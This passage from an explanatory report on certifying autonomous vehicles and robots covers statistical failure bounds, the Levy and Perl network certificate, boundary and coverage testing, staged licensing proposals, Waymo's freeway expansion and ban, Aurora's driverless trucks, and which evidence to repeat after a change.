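The calculation assumes a constant accident rate. If the developer updates the software every 600,000 hours, the 3 million hours cover five versions. The latest version's 600,000 hours alone support only a limit of five accidents per million hours. Earlier hours can still count if the developer shows, with separate evidence, that the updates did not make the vehicle more dangerous.

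A change in conditions can weaken the result even more. Suppose the vehicle spent 1% of its 3 million accident-free hours in rain and then moves to a city where it rains 20% of the time. Those 30,000 hours in rain are compatible with a rate of up to 100 accidents per million hours of rain. The vehicle's overall rate in the new city could therefore be 20 per million hours, 20 times the limit that the test seemed to support.

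### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems, including the camera network of an emergency braking system. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer must then show by sampling that the network's failure probability is no higher than δ. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so an outside tester can repeat it.

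The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many altered copies of it, for example with added glare or scratches. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

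Hoeffding's inequality applies to n independent results that each lie between 0 and 1. It states that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). Even if the measured failure rate is zero, t can be no larger than δ. Confidence of 1 − α therefore requires

n ≥ ln(1/α)/(2δ²),

whereas a test that simply counts failures and finds none needs only about ln(1/α)/δ samples. Levy and Perl use a δ of one in a billion and a confidence of 99%. They note that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it.

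| Highest acceptable failure probability | Samples for a zero-failure test | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

At 1,000 samples a second, the zero-failure test for one in a billion would take 53 days, and the test based on the inequality would take about 73 million years. The inequality requires so many samples because it allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses, while results hardly vary when failures are this rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and may force developers to abandon networks that are safe enough. For a δ this small, it makes certification impossible in practice.

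Another problem is that RoMA has to assume scores stay normally distributed beyond the range of its data. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, but a thousand altered images rarely include one much beyond three. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates for small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance were within 1% of the exact values. If that means one percentage point, the estimates could have been off by up to ten million times δ.

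The certificate also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses in the unaltered image. The threshold of one failure in a billion comes from aviation, where it applies to an hour of flight. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion images is a much weaker requirement than one in a billion hours.

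Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept, and it contains no measurements. Their most useful idea, which does not depend on the statistics, is that an authority would have to publish the acceptable failure rate and the conditions before anyone tests the system, so that a developer could not choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

### Three tests at the edge of a cliff

To find out whether the bounds are in the right place, testers have to generalise from the conditions they tried to those they did not. Suppose the toy robot, which has one front wheel, two rear wheels and a cliff sensor on a pole, stops safely in three tests. In one, the cliff edge lies straight across its path (0°), and in the other two it is turned 45° to the left and 45° to the right.

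The robot's shape justifies accepting the angles in between. At its top speed, it brakes in a straight line and its front wheel stops right at the edge. If the edge is at an angle θ, the nearer rear wheel stops at a distance of

l cos θ − (w/2) sin θ

from it, where l is the distance from the front wheel back to the rear axle and w is the distance between the rear wheels. This distance shrinks steadily as the angle grows. A robot that is safe at 45° is therefore safe at every smaller angle, and since it is symmetrical, the same is true on the other side.

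The three results do not justify accepting 60°, because they would be the same whether the rear wheel first went over the edge at 50° or at 80°. If l is 0.4 m and w is 0.5 m, the formula predicts that the wheel goes over at about 58°. But the model behind the formula leaves out skidding, so the prediction needs to be tested near 58° before anyone relies on it.

Even between the tested angles, the argument applies only to straight edges. Where a narrow section of floor juts out with a drop on both sides, a rear wheel could go over the edge while the sensor in the middle still detected floor.

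Engineers have no comparable formula for a camera network. The van's stopping distance increases steadily as the road gets more slippery, so braking tests on a dry and a very wet road give some idea of how it will brake on a damp one. But its camera might work in rain of 5 and 10 mm/h and fail at 7, perhaps because the wipers change speed at that point. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) warns that such black-box components perform in unknown ways in scenarios nobody has tested.

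### Searching for failures

Testers can find a boundary with far fewer tests if each result determines where they test next. The toy robot stops at 45° and falls at 90°, so they could first test the midpoint, 67.5°. It falls there too, so they would next test halfway between 45° and 67.5°. After six tests, they would know that the limit lies between 57.7° and 58.4°. Finding it that precisely with evenly spaced tests would take more than 60. This method works only if there is a single limit, so it could miss a second group of failures at smaller angles.

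When there are more variables, such as speed, grip and the shape of the edge, a program can search a simulation for the worst combination. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. If a rear wheel stops 40 cm from the edge at 0°, 11 cm at 45° and 2 cm at 55°, the program can next try angles around 55°. A record that the robot did not fall would give it no direction for the next run. Signal temporal logic can provide similar margins for more complicated rules. The search can still miss serious failures if the margin measures the wrong thing.

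Concentrating tests near the boundary reduces the number needed, but having many variables still makes the problem difficult. In Deglurkar and colleagues' simulated drone race, the bound on wrongly labelled states still loosened as the number of variables grew.

A search also finds failures far more often than they would happen in service, so testers cannot treat the failure rate in the search as the accident rate. They can correct for this with importance sampling, which *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) recommends, among other techniques, for rare events. Say a drone meets a violent gust on one flight in 10,000 and fails only in such gusts. Testers simulate 1,000 flights, each with such a gust, and 50 fail. The estimated failure rate is 50/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 200,000 flights. Ordinary random simulation would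 need 200,000 flights to produce one failure on average. But if the assumed gust frequency is wrong, the estimate will be wrong by the same factor.

### Reproducing a simulated failure

A failure in simulation may come from the simulation itself. If the simulated toy robot keeps falling off narrow peninsulas, the designers may have forgotten a requirement, or the simulator may have generated cliffs that could not exist. Physical tests can show which is true, but some failures occur only after a particular sequence of actions or when two parts of the software run in an unusual order. Those conditions are much harder to reproduce with a physical robot than its position beside a cliff.

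Testing the repair is difficult for the same reason. Suppose testers can reproduce a failure in one physical attempt out of 20. Ten attempts without a failure after the repair are weak evidence that it worked, because the unrepaired robot would have had a 60% chance of the same result. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure has become less frequent takes 59 attempts without a failure. If testers could not physically reproduce the failure before the repair, its absence in physical tests afterward is no evidence that the repair worked.

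Simulation is therefore best used first, to run through many conditions and narrow down where failures begin. Testers can then focus the slower physical tests on that region.

### How much of the ODD has been covered

Coverage measures how many of the permitted conditions the tests have included. Testers could divide the van's ODD into four bands of rain, five of speed, four of visibility and three of wind, plus two road types and two surface conditions. This gives 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 960 combinations, some of which the van's speed rule forbids. Testing each of the 21 behaviours in Shinde and colleagues' 2026 catalogue in every combination would raise the total to 20,160.

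A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as heavy rain with strong wind, at least once. Speed and visibility alone form 20 pairs, so this takes at least 20 tests, and a program can usually find a set that is not much larger. Twenty tests would include only about 2% of the 960 combinations and could miss a failure that requires heavy rain, strong wind and poor visibility together.

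A high coverage figure can also be misleading in ways that more tests would not fix. One successful test in a band does not show that the van is safe throughout it. Coverage also includes only the conditions on the list, so the van could reach 100% without being tested near a herd of cattle if its ODD omits them.

Weighting the conditions by how often they occur brings coverage closer to a measure of risk. Levy and Perl suggest a "risk budget", which multiplies the failure probability in each condition by that condition's share of operating time and requires the sum to be no more than δ. This would let a camera fail more often in rare glare than in ordinary light. It would also mean recalculating the budget before moving the vehicle to a sunnier city.

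### Permissions that grow in steps

Nobody can test everything before a vehicle enters service, so several proposals would grant it a narrow permission at first and widen that permission based on its performance.

For US Navy aircraft, Costello distinguishes a flight clearance, which engineers base on evidence about the aircraft, from a pilot's qualification, which depends largely on a commanding officer's trust. An autonomous aircraft needs evidence for both, because no qualified pilot is responsible for its decisions. Costello's eight assessments for a helicopter landing site cover one of those decisions. The Navy could in principle clear an aircraft for one capability at a time, for example landing first and choosing its own route later.

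Capabilities are easier to test separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built arenas that each test a particular skill of search-and-rescue robots, such as manoeuvring or handling objects. But designing the arenas was slow and expensive, and people still have to work out which skills a new task requires. Passing a test of one skill also shows little about the others. Costello's helicopter, for example, landed safely but flew towards trees.

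The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, proposed an approach more like a driving licence, with permissions that widen in stages. In Tate and colleagues' example, a reconnaissance drone has trouble with high winds, especially near trees and buildings. Its first licence covers light winds over flat ground. The next covers either stronger winds or obstacles, and the last covers both together. The middle step matters because a drone that can handle each difficulty alone may still hit a tree when it faces both.

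Each licence depends on dependability cases, which extend the safety case to other properties, such as reliability and security. The evidence can include proofs, tests and records from service. Part of the testing compares the drone's behaviour with an independent standard, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The standard does not have to contain the right answer to every situation. For example, it is easy to recognise that a vehicle is stuck, even though choosing a good path through rough ground is hard.

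The drone can enter service as soon as its limited licence is useful, and its operating data then help justify a wider one. Tate and colleagues admit they cannot say in advance how to carry out every step. In particular, they set no general rule for how much evidence is enough.

The British proposal comes from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University. The armed forces normally certify equipment as safe to operate and train people to operate it safely. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that an autonomous system fits neither process, because equipment certifiers do not assess judgement and crew trainers do not assess training data. They propose a third status, "safe to operate itself safely".

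In the hypothetical model that Spayne and colleagues published in 2024, a system would first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment. It would receive full accreditation after extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authority could withdraw that accreditation at any time. The process also includes an early decision on whether the system needs to be autonomous, and Spayne and colleagues consider it currently unviable to buy autonomous systems by default. The model does not specify how many hours count as extensive use. By the failure-free calculation, 10,000 hours without an accident would support an upper limit of only 300 accidents per million hours.

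### How Waymo widened its service

Driverless car companies have also expanded in steps, though their official ODDs hardly show it. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California in August, covers all types of road a taxi can use, including freeways. It also covers all speed limits, all hours and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from the map, this description had not changed since the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved it in March 2025.

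The service expanded more slowly. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. TechSpot reported that early-access users would get these rides first. A year later, the company was also using freeways in Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The filing allows this difference because Waymo can restrict its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather without changing the ODD.

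Regulators review some of the steps. The DMV approved a larger area on 21 November 2025, and in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for it. But the ODD filing gives no test results. It states that Waymo completes "a thorough validation process" before operating without a human driver in a new area, and then keeps monitoring performance. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) similarly reports that the system handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that Waymo will prepare for snow in the same systematic way.

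An evidence-based licence would link each new operating condition to a claim and the results that support it. Waymo publishes crash data for its driverless service, but a total that comes mostly from city streets is weak evidence about freeways, just as 3 million hours in mostly dry weather are weak evidence about rain.

The freeway expansion lasted about a year before the DMV's ban of November 2026. Potter notes that this was the second time that year Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, reports that besides the cars that entered construction zones, one tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic.

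Both situations are uncommon, so a fleet can drive on freeways for a long time and learn little about either. If one freeway hour in 10,000 involved a construction closure, a million hours would include only 100 with one. Even with no failures in those 100 hours, a tester could rule out only failure rates above three per 100 hours. A tester who recorded "freeways" as a single covered condition would not notice how little testing these situations had received.

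A narrower licence that excluded construction zones might not have prevented the incidents either, because a car has to recognise a closure before it can stay out of it.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora, a US company that develops driverless trucks, has expanded route by route. By July 2026 it had ten driverless freight routes across the southern United States, and its system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026). Even if those miles included no crash of any kind, the most they could support is a limit of one crash per 147,000 miles. A limit of one fatal crash per 50 million miles would take 150 million miles without a fatal crash to support.

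Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora's second-generation trucks have new, cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. The new trucks can also run without the observer who had ridden along as a safeguard. The earlier miles presumably came almost entirely from the old hardware, so they count as evidence for the new trucks only if Aurora can show that the new sensors and computers perform at least as well.

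The company that fits Aurora's equipment aims to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). A larger fleet gathers evidence faster but exposes more people to any fault the tests have missed.

California is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A test permit resembles the first step of a licence because it lets a company gather evidence in a new place before offering a full service there.

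### What to repeat after a change

A change to one component rarely invalidates all the evidence, but engineers need to know which evidence depended on it. For the delivery van, the division might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained planner under the same supervisor | The proof that the supervisor keeps the van in its envelope | Tests of how well the van does its job, how often the supervisor intervenes and whether the computer meets its deadlines |
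| A new camera | Braking tests | Detection tests in each kind of light and weather, and the monitors' false-alarm rates |
| New tyres or a heavier load | Most camera tests | Stopping distances, the safe envelope and tests of the backup controller |
| A new city | Tests of individual parts | The estimate of overall risk, and tests of local roads, signs and weather |

The middle column uses "may" because components can affect each other in unexpected ways. A new camera that produces larger images could slow the computer and delay the brakes. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, warn that any change to a formally verified system risks invalidating its proofs unless engineers reapply the formal methods to the new specification.

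A mechanical change can invalidate a software test. If the toy robot's designers widen its rear axle from 0.5 to 0.9 m to make it more stable, the angle at which a rear wheel goes over the edge decreases from 58° to about 42°. The robot would now fail the 45° test it once passed, although its sensor and software are the same. Engineers can use the formula to identify which test to repeat, but without one they would have to repeat all three.

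Waymo's filing applies one ODD description to two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. Both can be allowed to drive in the same conditions even if they brake differently or carry their sensors at different heights, so each vehicle needs its own evidence for braking and sensing.

After an update, engineers usually run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. These cannot reveal new kinds of failure that the earlier tests were not designed to detect. Adding a safety check can create such a failure. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787, where engineers built a test for misaligned transponder data into the software that corrected the data. Nobody set a standard for the new correction routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long recovery took.

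Repeated certification also gives unsafe networks more chances to pass. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any important update, and they expect developers to retrain and resubmit a network that fails. At 99% confidence, an unsafe network has up to a 1% chance of passing. If a developer submitted 100 independent unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passed could reach 63%. The authority would have to count the attempts and use new samples each time.

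A vehicle that learns in service changes without any update from its developer, so Tate and colleagues expect it to need continuous certification. Regression tests could run at fixed intervals, or whenever a monitor detects the vehicle's decisions drifting from the standard. If the tests show that the vehicle has become less dependable, its operator can narrow the licence or, where possible, reset the software to the version that first entered service.
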